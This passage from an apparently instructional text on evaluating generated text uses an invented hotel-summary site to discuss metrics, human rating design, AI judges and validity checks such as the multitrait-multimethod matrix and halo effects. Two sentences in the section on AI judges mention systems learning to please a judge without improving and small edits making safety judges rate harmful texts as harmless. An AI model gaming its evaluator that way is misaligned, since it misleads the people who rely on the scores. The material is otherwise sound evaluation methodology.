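$$P = a\,z(S) - \bigl(w_1 z(C_1) + w_2 z(C_2) + \dots + w_n z(C_n)\bigr)$$

The term $S$ measures task success as how often the caller and the system exchanged the right information, such as the departure city, corrected for chance. Each $C$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. The function $z$ converts a value into standard deviations above or below the average, so that evaluators can compare seconds with counts. The weights $a$ and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the ones that best predict callers' reported satisfaction in a linear regression.

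Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each of two systems. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and the number of repair utterances, which correct misunderstandings, a weight of 0.78. Together they accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The total number of utterances dropped out of the equation, partly because it was correlated with the number of repairs (0.91). System B completed fewer tasks than system A but needed far fewer repairs, and it scored higher overall (0.44 versus −0.44), though the difference fell just short of significance.

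Researchers then applied the method to real calls to a train-timetable service. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that accurate speech recognition, task success and elapsed time, in that order, contributed most to callers' satisfaction. According to a 2021 review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, evaluators of dialogue systems now use PARADISE much less, and mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest a similar regression for generated text, predicting overall quality from ratings of separate properties, though they found little research of this kind.

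For the booking site, travellers could rate their satisfaction with each summary, and a regression could estimate how much completeness, fluency and clarity each contribute. The main difficulty is that these ratings are likely to be correlated. If two predictors have a correlation of $r$, the uncertainty in each weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.91, as in the PARADISE example, makes the standard errors of the weights 2.4 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated properties. At the correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 that Belz, Mille and Howcroft report between ratings of different text properties, they are about 3 to 7 times as large. Replacing a few travellers in the sample could then make fluency look crucial and clarity irrelevant, or the reverse.

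Hajdinjak and Mihelič (*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, 2006) advise removing one of any two predictors with a correlation above 0.7. This makes the remaining weights more stable, but it doesn't show that the removed property is unimportant. Callers may well dislike long conversations, even if the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of repairs.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič also tested a weather information service twice, with 76 users and then with 68. From each test they derived an equation for users' satisfaction with how the service managed the conversation, and the two equations had no predictor in common. The number of times the service had no data to offer mattered most in the first experiment but had no significant effect in the second. Part of this change may reflect a real difference between the systems, because a person managed the conversations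 in the first experiment and a program did so in the second. The weights from one system did not carry over to the other, and Walker and colleagues had themselves warned against applying weights to other systems or tasks.

The satisfaction score also needs a definition. PARADISE studies typically added up answers to eight questions, including whether the system was easy to understand and whether the user would use it regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite critics who objected that the total means something only if all eight questions measure the same thing.

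Regression would mislead the booking site in two further ways. If every summary is grammatical, grammaticality can't explain differences in satisfaction, so it gets no weight, even if garbled text would anger travellers. Travellers who read only the summary can't tell when it contradicts the listing, so accuracy may get little weight too. The site would learn more about accuracy by asking guests how satisfied they are after their stay.

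### One overall preference, or one outcome

Given these difficulties, the site could drop the list, show travellers both summaries of a hotel and ask which they prefer. This takes one question and one test, and the site doesn't need to estimate weights because travellers do the weighing themselves. An overall preference may also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. In Cao, Liu and colleagues' *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 language models compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and also picked an overall winner. Weighted combinations of the attributes predicted about 82% of the models' overall choices, so even a very long list left many of those choices unexplained.

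Van der Lee and colleagues recommend measuring properties separately. They cite Hastie and Belz, who argue that overall success in communicating is often too abstract to measure directly, and that evaluators should weight separate properties by how much each contributes to it.

*JudgeProfile* also suggests that an overall preference is hard to interpret because judges who agree on how two responses differ can still weigh those differences differently. Seven people compared 23 pairs of responses. Any two of them agreed on the overall winner in 62.1% of cases, but on single attributes in 92.3%. The sample is small, and most of the pairs were picked because models disagreed about them, but the pattern also appeared among the models on thousands of pairs. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better, although all 19 judged the same plan more specific and the 18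 whose answers were consistent judged the other one more insightful.

Agreement was weaker on some important attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of cases. Travellers may likewise agree easily that summary A is warmer and summary B is plainer, but still need to check the listing to see which is more accurate.

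If 55% of travellers prefer B, the site can't tell whether B is better or whether its sample contained many people who like short texts. With a separate score for each property, it can reweight the scores for business travellers or families without collecting new ratings. Cao and colleagues similarly fitted new weights to the models' existing attribute judgements. This raised agreement with reference labels, many of them based on human preferences, from 66.5% to 72.0% on held-out pairs. But for three of the four models on which they compared methods, retraining the model itself on all the available labels worked better than reweighting. Separate scores are easier to adapt and explain, but they may predict people's choices less well.

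A live test of a task outcome, such as the share of bookings that end in a complaint or a cancellation, gives stronger evidence than a preference because it measures the effect of the summaries. Researchers seldom measure such outcomes. Van der Lee and colleagues found this kind of evaluation in three of the 2018 papers (3%), while an earlier survey found it in nearly 25% of papers from 2005 to 2014.

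Comparing two summarization systems by how many bookings guests regret takes a lot of data. If 5% of bookings go wrong with system A and 4% with system B, a booking site needs about 6,700 bookings per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large site can manage that within days, but a university team usually can't. Even then, the developers wouldn't learn what to fix, and a summary that fails to mention the lift could strand a few guests without visibly changing the average. The site would do best to choose between A and B on a few separate properties, then use a live test to find out whether the winner causes fewer regretted bookings.

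### The choice for the hotel summaries

After going through the four questions, the site might sort its 17 candidates like this:

| Role | Properties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Completeness; agreement with the listing | Failures cost travellers money or a usable room, and the systems may well differ |
| Secondary | Plain tone; clarity | The systems differ, but failures do less harm |
| Pass mark | Grammaticality; appropriateness; length | Nearly every summary should pass |
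| Appendix | Fluency; simplicity; variety; predictability | They describe the systems and are unlikely to change the decision |
| Live test | Usefulness for booking; even treatment of hotels | They need many bookings or many comparable hotels |
| Not scored separately | Warnings; inviting tone; naturalness; truth about the hotel | Warnings belong to completeness and inviting tone is the other end of plain tone; naturalness isn't a goal; outdated listings affect both systems |

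Raters have to check both main properties against facts about the hotel. Each rating takes a minute, and allowing for two tests requires 180 hotels, so the raters need 36 hours. The site can have people rate the secondary properties for only 50 hotels, which takes 300 ratings and 100 minutes per property.

The site also needs a rule for when the two main properties favour different systems. This could easily happen, because a summary that states more facts has more chances to get one wrong. The site might choose the more complete system unless its summaries contradict the listing significantly more often. It should write the rule down before anyone rates a summary.

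Kamath and colleagues faced a similar choice in their 2024 study of accommodation highlights. Belz and colleagues use their study to show how a company might move from broad wishes to specific entries in QCET:

| Broad wish | Kamath and colleagues | The invented booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Good language | Grammaticality | Grammaticality as a pass mark, fluency in the appendix |
| The main selling points | Informativeness and clarity | Completeness as a main property, clarity as a secondary one |
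| Few mistakes | Absence of additions; consistency with the input | Agreement with the listing |
| The right length | Controlled, not scored | A limit that every summary must meet |

Kamath and colleagues assessed five properties and covered mistakes in more detail. With two separate scores, developers can see whether a system invents facts or distorts real ones, but this takes twice as many ratings as one score. The site could have raters note the type of each mistake while scoring agreement with the listing, and report the two types without testing them separately.

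The larger difference is in content. QCET classes informativeness as a property that raters judge from the text alone, so they could fail to notice that the text omits the lift. The site's list of needed facts takes more work to prepare, but it lets raters see the omission.

Controlling length, as Kamath and colleagues did, is worth copying because it removes the need for one set of ratings and stops a system from scoring higher on completeness by writing more.

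## Matching each definition to a question, metric or AI judge

The booking site has chosen completeness and agreement with the listing as its main properties and has defined each one. It now needs ways to score them, and the candidates include published metrics, questions to travellers and prompts for a language model. The definitions let the site reject most of these candidates before it pays for any ratings.

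For each candidate measure, the site can ask what input it takes, what change in a summary would move its score, and whether that change is part of the definition. Completeness, for example, depends on a list of facts the summary needs, so a program that takes only the summary as input can't measure it. A measure with the right input can still respond to the wrong changes, such as a longer sentence or a rarer adjective.

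Yang and colleagues, who found that papers seldom make this match, include a similar step in their checklist for evaluators. They recommend naming the property beside each metric and checking that the formula suits it. Their example of a bad match is using word overlap as evidence of logical coherence or factual consistency.

### Six metrics on paper

BLEU takes a summary and one or more reference summaries as input. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share $p_n$ of the summary's sequences that also occur in a reference, and then combines the shares:

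$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $b$ is a penalty for summaries shorter than the reference. Suppose a copywriter's reference is "Rooms cost €95 and there is no lift". Two other sentences of the same length score as follows:

| Sentence | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rooms cost €95 and there is a lift" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
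| "You pay €95 but must take the stairs" | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

BLEU gives the false sentence a high score and the true one a zero. Evaluators normally compute BLEU over many texts, which makes zeros rare, but the same changes still affect the score. Replacing "no" with "a" makes the sentence disagree with the listing but lowers the score only a little, while rewording the sentence violates none of the site's definitions and lowers the score far more.

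ROUGE also counts shared sequences, but evaluators can compute it as the share of the reference's sequences that the summary contains. For single words, the false sentence scores 88% and the sentence about the stairs scores 13%. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, then compares the two texts' words by the similarity of these lists. It would give the sentence about the stairs more credit, but the false sentence would probably still score well because it differs from the reference by one word.

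A grammar checker needs only the summary as input. Most checkers also flag misspellings and sentence fragments, which the site's definition of grammaticality excludes, so the site has to switch those rules off.

A factual-consistency metric compares the summary with its source. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes some metrics that classify statements as supported or unsupported, and others that generate questions and check whether both texts give the same answers. Developers often train the classifiers on errors planted in correct texts, and such classifiers have had trouble with real errors. The metric should flag any information the source doesn't contain, even if it is true, such as a real tram stop that isn't in the listing.

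The last candidate is a count of how many items the summary covers from the list of facts that travellers need. *TN-Eval* (2025), a protocol for evaluating therapy notes, uses a similar count. Therapists mark which rubric items a note covers without going back to the transcript of a 45-minute session, and they check the note's faithfulness to the transcript separately. Marking coverage without the transcript saves time, but a note can get credit for an item that it reports wrongly. The site's definition gives credit only for correctly stated facts, so its list has to include the correct price as well as the word "price".

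| Measure | Input besides the summary | What moves the score | Completeness | Agreement with the listing | Grammaticality | Fluency | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference summaries | Word sequences that no reference contains | No | No | No | No | No |
| ROUGE | Reference summaries | Overlap with the reference's word sequences | No | No | No | No | No |
| BERTScore | Reference summaries | Words far in meaning from those in the reference | No | No | No | No | No |
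| Grammar checker | None | Broken rules | No | No | Yes, with the right settings | No | No |
| Factual-consistency metric | The listing | Unsupported statements | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Count of covered facts | Needed facts with their correct values | Needed facts added, dropped or misstated | Yes | Only for needed facts | No | No | No |

A factual-consistency metric can't measure completeness, because a summary that states only one correct fact has no unsupported statements. A count of covered facts doesn't change when a summary invents a swimming pool. None of the six metrics suits fluency or appropriateness, so the site needs people or an AI judge for those.

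### A test on weather forecasts

BLEU might be a rough measure of fluency, despite the table's verdict, because it rewards word sequences that people have used, and a text made of such sequences may well read smoothly. *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) tested this kind of claim on wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs.

In one study, 14 experienced forecast readers rated seven kinds of weather forecast text, one written by professional forecasters and six produced by different systems. Five of the seven kinds took their content from the professional forecasts, so they differed only in wording. The readers saw the weather data and gave one score for "clarity and readability" and another for "accuracy and appropriateness". Three meteorologists wrote reference forecasts from the same data. The researchers then correlated each metric's average scores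 for the seven kinds of text with the readers' average ratings.

| Metric | Clarity, all seven | Accuracy, all seven | Clarity, same content | Accuracy, same content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-5 (BLEU with more weight on rare sequences) | 0.70 | −0.12 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.58 | −0.28 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.43 | −0.31 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| String-edit distance | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

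Some metrics tracked clarity, especially when the content was the same, but none correlated significantly with accuracy. Readers rated one system, which filled in templates following a forecaster's flowchart, second for accuracy, but all five metrics ranked it last. The weak link to accuracy matters because readers seem to care more about content than ease of reading. In an earlier comparison of pairs of forecasts, when readers found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate, they judged the more accurate one more appropriate overall in 55% of cases and the easier one in 18%.

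The evidence for clarity is limited. Each correlation uses at most seven points, and Reiter and Belz acknowledge that none would be significant under a strict analysis. The forecasts are also short and use a tiny vocabulary, unlike hotel summaries.

The origin of the reference texts can also bias the result. In a first experiment, the meteorologists made the references by editing the professional forecasts. BLEU gave those forecasts 0.95 and the next best texts 0.69, although expert readers ranked the professional forecasts third. Reiter and Belz suspect a similar effect in the 2005 study of paraphrases that found nearly the opposite pattern, with metrics tracking content but not fluency. Its only reference was the text to be paraphrased, so the metrics may have given higher scores to systems that changed little.

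Reiter and Belz compare metrics with surrogate measures in medicine, such as judging an HIV treatment by the level of virus in the blood instead of by deaths. Medical researchers expect a surrogate to correlate with the outcome and have a plausible biological link to it. The site should likewise require a reason to expect a score to change with the property, because a correlation without such a reason may disappear when the systems change.

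### What later studies found

Later studies have mostly confirmed the doubts about BLEU and ROUGE. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested 21 metrics, including some based on grammar, and found that they only weakly reflected human judgements. The metrics could still help developers find inputs on which a system did badly.

Reference-based metrics also depend on which references are used. *References Matter* (2025) ranked the same summarisation systems 100 times, each time with a different random selection of human-written references. With one reference per document, BLEU's rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with each other, as did ROUGE's, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. On news articles, one common version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Buying ten references per hotel would cost the booking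 site more than having people rate the summaries.

Similarity to a reference is a particularly poor goal when the systems write better than the person who wrote the reference. When the same researchers had three students rate summaries of 48 documents, the students typically scored the language models' summaries above the human-written ones, and the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of the ancient physician Galen's Greek, three translations that people had scored as near-perfect got BLEU scores between 9% and 18%.

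BERTScore did better there, with a correlation of 0.75 with human scores. But *Lexara-RF* (2026), on systems that answer questions about data with text and charts, reports 0.46 for BERTScore, 0.24 for a version of ROUGE and 0.18 for BLEU. According to the Galen study, these correlations depend on how much the texts vary in quality, which evaluators seldom know in advance. The site could use BERTScore to detect when a new version of system A writes very differently from the last one, but it would still have to read the summaries to find out whether they were worse.

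### Writing one question about one thing

People can judge any of the site's properties if they get the right question and materials. Each question should cover only one property. A question covers more than one if a summary could do well on one part of it and badly on another. For example, a summary can be grammatical but hard to read, so the site should ask about grammar and readability separately.

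Reiter and Belz asked readers two questions, each of which combined two properties. The scores for the two questions had a correlation of 0.58, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from readers failing to separate clarity from accuracy.

The definition also determines what raters see. They need the listing to judge whether a summary agrees with it, but it would distract them when they judge fluency. The question should repeat the definition's wording where it can, since a rater halfway through 100 summaries will remember the question better than the instructions.

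### Rating, comparing or marking errors

The type of property suggests the kind of answer to ask for. For a correctness property, raters can mark errors to be counted, which also shows developers where each error is. For a goodness property such as fluency, it makes sense to have raters compare two summaries. For a feature such as formality, a scale from "very informal" to "very formal" records how formal a text is.

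Van der Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which rankings were more reliable than ratings and less affected by the order of the texts. But if raters compare every pair, two systems need one comparison per hotel and six systems need 15. Comparisons also can't show whether both summaries are bad, so a property with a pass mark needs a yes-or-no question.

If the site does use rating scales, they recommend seven points with a verbal label for each. Asking several questions per property also helps, since five questions on a seven-point scale give raters 35 points with which to distinguish texts. That may make ratings as reliable as rankings, though they know of no direct test. They also suggest a practice round with one very good and one very bad text, so that raters settle on how to use the scale before their scores count.

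Every rater should score the same number of texts from each system. In Reiter and Belz's first experiment, one expert gave an average score of 4.17, while the average across all experts was 3.06. That expert rated four texts from one system and one from another, which may have raised the first system's score.

### Who should rate

Specialists are better than ordinary readers at finding certain problems, but they judge differently. Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that experts' judgements predict readers' judgements only to a limited extent, and generally prefer large groups of readers. Reiter and Belz found closer agreement on the wording of forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87 between nine experienced forecast readers and 21 people who had never used such forecasts. They asked only experienced readers about accuracy because they doubted that the others could judge it.

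For the booking site, the choice depends on what the raters have to know:

| Property | Question | Materials | Answer | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | "Which of these facts does the summary state correctly?" | List of needed facts with correct values | Ticks | Any careful reader |
| Agreement with the listing | "Underline every statement that the listing doesn't support." | The listing | Marked text | Any careful reader |
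| Grammaticality | "Underline each grammatical error and write a correction." | The site's grammar rules | Marked text | An editor |
| Fluency | "Which summary could you read with fewer stops?" | Two summaries of one hotel | Choice of one | Travellers |
| Appropriateness | "Does the summary contain any of these violations?" | The described situation and the list of violations | Ticks and a comment box | People from the named audience |

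Travellers have already said which facts they need, so the raters who score completeness by checking for those facts don't have to be travellers. The developers' colleagues are convenient raters for any of these questions, but they may recognise the systems' styles.

### What goes into an AI judge's prompt

An AI judge can take any input that a person can, including the definition, so in principle it can pass the matching test for every property in the table, but it may not follow the definition. A prompt for completeness should contain the site's full definition with exclusions and borderline cases, the needed facts with their correct values, and one summary without its system's name. It should ask for a yes or no on each fact and for the words in the summary that support the answer. A person can check quoted words in seconds, but a paragraph of reasoning is harder to check. Chehbouni and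 colleagues note that researchers have tested whether judges' explanations are coherent, but not whether they reflect how the judge reached its score.

Small changes to an AI judge's prompt can change which property it measures. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers prompted judges to rate fluency on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. The original raters judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale from 1 to 5, with five summaries in view. One paper used its own definition, which added spelling and punctuation, and a three-point scale. Another kept the original wording but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition and asked which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage", which brings in the source article. All three still compared their judges with the same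 human ratings.

Judges also respond to things that aren't in any definition, such as the order of the two texts, their length, and whether a model from the judge's own family wrote one of them. The site can show each pair in both orders and avoid using a judge from the same family as A or B.

### Four assumptions about AI judges

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted AI judges too early, on the strength of four assumptions.

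Researchers assume that an AI judge can replace human judgement and support this by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. But those ratings may be invalid, and the correlation may be artificially high when the raters were very unsure.

They also assume that models are capable evaluators because the models perform well on other tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues cite two studies against this assumption. Hu and colleagues found that judges mix up properties, and in the other study, small changes to harmful texts led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

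Another assumption is that judges allow evaluation to scale. But when developers use a judge to train systems as well as to test them, a system may learn to score well with the judge without getting better at its task. The booking site would have this problem if the makers of system A had trained it with the site's own judge.

The last assumption is that judges save money. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges usually do, but point to other drawbacks, including lost work for paid raters, energy use, and social biases that judges may repeat. They add that researchers also praised crowdsourcing platforms as cheap and scalable before the quality of the data declined.

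Some of the evidence on AI judges' capability comes from models that have since been replaced, and current judges may follow a definition much better. The argument about human judgement doesn't depend on the model, because even a perfect judge would agree poorly with people who had answered a different question.

There are still good reasons to use judges. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports a comparison in which judges agreed with people better than older metrics did, although the correlations were low to moderate and varied a lot. Unlike BLEU, a judge doesn't need reference summaries. It can also score every summary after every change to a system, which the site could never pay people to do. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves see value in judges for longer, more realistic evaluations, and for sparing people from reading harmful material. The site could have people score the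 comparison that decides between A and B, and use a judge for daily checks on the properties where its scores have matched people's.

### What to report

A reader who sees "completeness: 67%" can't tell which facts counted, who counted them, or what the raters saw. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), the third version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, is a form for recording these details. Its five sections cover the experiment's documents, the systems, the sample of texts and the raters, the properties, and ethics. Evaluators fill in the section on properties once for each property.

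For raters, the form asks how many there were, whether they were specialists, whether they were paid, and whether the researchers knew them or took part themselves. For each property, it asks for the definition and the question exactly as raters saw them. The booking site's entries might include these:

| Entry | Completeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Name shown to raters | "Needed facts" | "Smooth reading" |
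| Standard name in QCET | No exact match; Absence of Omissions is for texts that should contain their whole input | Fluency, limited to wording |
| Question, word for word | "Which of these facts does the summary state correctly?" | "Which summary could you read with fewer stops?" |
| Form of answer | A tick for each fact | A choice between two summaries |
| Calculation of the score | Share of needed facts, averaged over raters and hotels | Share of comparisons that each system won |
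| Agreement between raters | How often two raters ticked the same facts, corrected for chance | How often two raters chose the same summary, corrected for chance |

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment, when registering the plan. Writing down the exact question then gives the site a last chance to notice if the question asks about two things. The form is long, and they admit that filling it in for the first time takes considerable effort.

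The datasheet covers evaluations by people. For an automatic metric, the site should also report the software version and settings, because libraries compute BLEU in slightly different ways, as van der Lee and colleagues point out. For an AI judge, it should report the exact model, the full prompt and the agreement with human scores for each property. It should name the property that each score is meant to reflect, and leave out any score for which it can't name one.

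## Testing whether a measure tracks its property and nothing else

A measure can seem sound and still fail in use. For example, an AI judge whose prompt contains the full definition of completeness may still give higher scores to smooth prose, so the booking site has to examine actual scores. It can check whether they agree with other measures of the same property and differ from measures of other properties. It can also edit summaries to test whether the scores respond as the definition requires.

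### Two properties and two methods

Suppose a developer at the site skips the detailed prompts and uses a single prompt to ask the AI judge to score each summary from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and for completeness. Trained raters score the same 200 summaries. The set includes summaries from older versions of both systems, because the current versions make too few grammatical errors to compare. The judge's scores correlate with the raters' at 0.60 for grammaticality and 0.55 for completeness. Published correlations are often lower, so the developer wants to start using the judge.

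A colleague then correlates the judge's grammaticality scores with its completeness scores and gets 0.80. The judge's grammaticality scores correlate more strongly with its own completeness scores than with the raters' grammaticality scores. The raters' scores for the two properties correlate at only 0.25, which makes sense, since a grammatically flawless summary can easily leave out the lift.

The colleague has used a method from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two properties (they called them traits) with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a teaching text, describes this as partly an attempt to give researchers a procedure they could actually carry out. Here is the site's matrix, with invented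 numbers:

| | Raters: grammaticality | Raters: completeness | Judge: grammaticality | Judge: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: grammaticality | (0.85) | | | |
| Raters: completeness | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
| Judge: grammaticality | **0.60** | 0.45 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: completeness | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0.80 | (0.94) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself, and they should be the highest in the table. The bold numbers are correlations between two methods measuring the same property. They are the convergent evidence, so they should be well above zero and higher than the 0.45s, which are correlations between different methods measuring different properties. The site's judge passes all of these checks.

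It fails the remaining requirement, that a bold number be higher than the correlation between two different properties scored by the same method. The bold numbers, 0.60 and 0.55, are both below that correlation, which is 0.80. This is probably because the judge's two scores have something in common besides the summaries, such as the prompt, the scale, or one overall impression.

The developer couldn't have discovered this from the bold numbers alone. Imagine a judge that forms a single impression, weighs grammaticality and completeness equally, and prints the same number under both headings. If the raters' scores for the two properties correlate at $r$, this judge's number correlates with each of them at

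$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

With $r = 0.25$, that value is 0.79, so a judge that does not distinguish between the properties could agree with people better than the site's judge does.

The methods in the matrix should be as independent as possible, because two measures with the same flaw will agree. Two AI judges are a weak pair, especially if one company made both. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that, after allowing for differences in how judges use the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

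### What the matrix revealed about expert ratings

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to text generation as part of a framework called MetricEval. They used it on SummEval, for which three experts had rated 1,700 news summaries from 17 systems for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a method and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings.

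The experts agreed well with each other on coherence (0.69 to 0.81), consistency (0.68 to 0.79) and relevance (0.72 to 0.79), but less well on fluency (0.40 to 0.63). However, each expert's own coherence and relevance ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as highly as different experts' ratings of coherence. The experts had separate definitions for the two properties, but may have been rating much the same quality.

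The fluency ratings look worse in the full matrix than in the agreement figures. The first expert's fluency ratings agreed less with the second expert's fluency ratings (0.53) than with the second expert's *relevance* ratings (0.74). A ceiling effect may have contributed, since Haldar and colleagues found that most summaries in this data set had top marks for fluency.

Xiao and colleagues then compared 16 kinds of automatic metric with the experts. One was G-Eval, which prompts a language model to score a named property. With GPT-4 as the model, the coherence version agreed with the experts' coherence ratings at 0.65, and with their fluency and relevance ratings at 0.75 each. The fluency version agreed with the fluency ratings at only 0.60, so the coherence version was the better measure of fluency. These figures come from only 17 systems, so a gap of 0.10 is weak evidence. However, this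 overlap between properties appeared across the G-Eval scores, whose correlations with one another often exceeded 0.70.

A metric called SummaQA, by contrast, responded only to consistency. It agreed with the experts slightly less than G-Eval's consistency version did, but Xiao and colleagues considered it the more desirable consistency metric because the other properties didn't affect it. Someone who chose metrics by their highest correlation with human ratings would have rejected it.

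### One impression that colours every score

In the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate properties. The booking site's rater who was charmed by A's "warm welcome" showed this effect.

Belz and colleagues reported correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between properties as different as readability and similarity in meaning, though this may be an extreme case. Collecting the ratings separately, as some of those studies did, prevents raters from copying one answer into the next box, but they may still base both ratings on the same general impression of the text.

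*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) examines this problem in essays by learners of English. Raters had given each of 140 essays an overall score, then scored it on ten aspects, such as accuracy, logic and fluency. This order invites a halo effect, in which the overall impression influences the aspect scores. Bannò and colleagues asked language models for only an overall score and compared it with the reference scores for the individual aspects. The correlations were strong, so a model could appear to assess "logicality" without considering logic.

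They proposed a harder test, which compares each writer's scores with that writer's own average. A judge has to identify the aspects on which the writer is relatively strong or weak, so an overall impression doesn't help. Three language models tended to beat a single human rater at finding relative weaknesses, while the human raters were better at finding relative strengths. The booking site could similarly check whether its judge can tell that B's summary of the Harbour House is stronger on plain tone than on completeness.

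In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) examined whether AI judges have a stronger halo than people, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and similar factors, then looked at the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals on different competencies rise and fall together, the judge probably has a halo.

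The average correlation among the judges' leftovers was 0.26. No comparable human data existed for the Brazilian essays, so Sunkavalli compared this average with the one for trained raters scoring English essays, which was 0.15. The difference just exceeded the planned margin of 0.10, which under the planned analysis suggested that the judges had a stronger halo than the raters.

Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and analysed everyone together. The result reversed:

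| English essays | Two human raters, analysed alone | The same raters, analysed with the judges | Typical AI judge, analysed with the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 |

The human raters' scores hadn't changed, but their halo figures had risen sharply, probably because the model estimates an essay's quality from the scores of everyone in the analysis. With only two raters, the model can count an impression they share as part of the essay's quality, which leaves little to measure as halo. When 11 judges are added, the shared impression shows up as halo.

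Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison came after the first result was known. The site can't compare its judge's halo with a figure from someone else's paper, so it needs people and the judge to score the same summaries on the same properties, and it needs to analyse both sets of scores together.

When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate request, the halo figure fell for five of them, and the typical figure fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests by default to limit the same effect. This costs more, since five properties take five requests, but it is an easy first repair for the site's judge.

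### Qualities that really go together

Two scores can be highly correlated because of a halo effect, but also because the texts themselves range from bad to good on both properties, as with fluency and grammaticality.

Researchers have used statistical models to look for the separate abilities behind language models' scores on many benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that these analyses tended to find one dominant ability, which largely reflected model size. When Kearns built model size into the analysis, the dominant ability disappeared and more interpretable abilities emerged.

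The booking site can take a similar precaution by calculating the correlations separately for each system. If the judge's grammaticality and completeness scores correlate at 0.80 across all 200 summaries but at 0.30 within each system, most of the overall correlation came from differences between the old and new systems.

The human raters read the same texts as the judge, and in the site's matrix their scores for the two properties correlated at 0.25, so the texts themselves can hardly account for the judge's 0.80. If the raters' scores had also correlated at 0.80, the site couldn't have told from the matrix whether the properties really went together or whether a halo effect had inflated both correlations.

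To separate those explanations, the site can create texts in which the two properties are unrelated. It can take 50 good summaries and make three more versions of each, one with grammatical errors, one with needed facts removed, and one with both. Across the resulting 200 texts, summaries with grammatical errors are no more likely than the others to be missing facts. If a judge's two scores still correlate strongly on this set, the judge is letting one property affect its score for the other.

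### Editing the text on purpose

Hu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with human raters in an early study, which suggested that the model confused properties. They then ran an experiment of this kind, using 18 types of edit, each meant to damage one property and any broader property that includes it. To damage grammaticality, they introduced spelling mistakes, wrong verb forms or swapped words. For coherence, they reordered sentences or added connectives that didn't fit, such as "therefore" between unrelated statements. For informativeness, they deleted a sentence or replaced specific words with general ones, so that "tablet" became "device".

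GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts, and the judges then scored every version for 11 properties. A property's score should fall if the edit was meant to damage that property, and otherwise stay the same. Forty human annotators checked a sample to see whether the edits had the intended effects, and with detailed definitions their judgements matched the expectations in 94.4% of cases.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores, on a five-point scale, fell for three of the edits. Bold marks the property each edit was meant to damage.

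| Edit | Grammaticality | Informativeness | Freedom from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.52 | **3.68** |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | **0.11** | 0.05 |

In the second row, a grammatical sentence lost almost three points for grammar because it contained a false fact, which is a halo effect. The third row shows the reverse problem, which would matter more to the booking site. Deleting a whole sentence barely changed the informativeness score, so a judge like this might score a summary about the same whether or not it mentions the lift.

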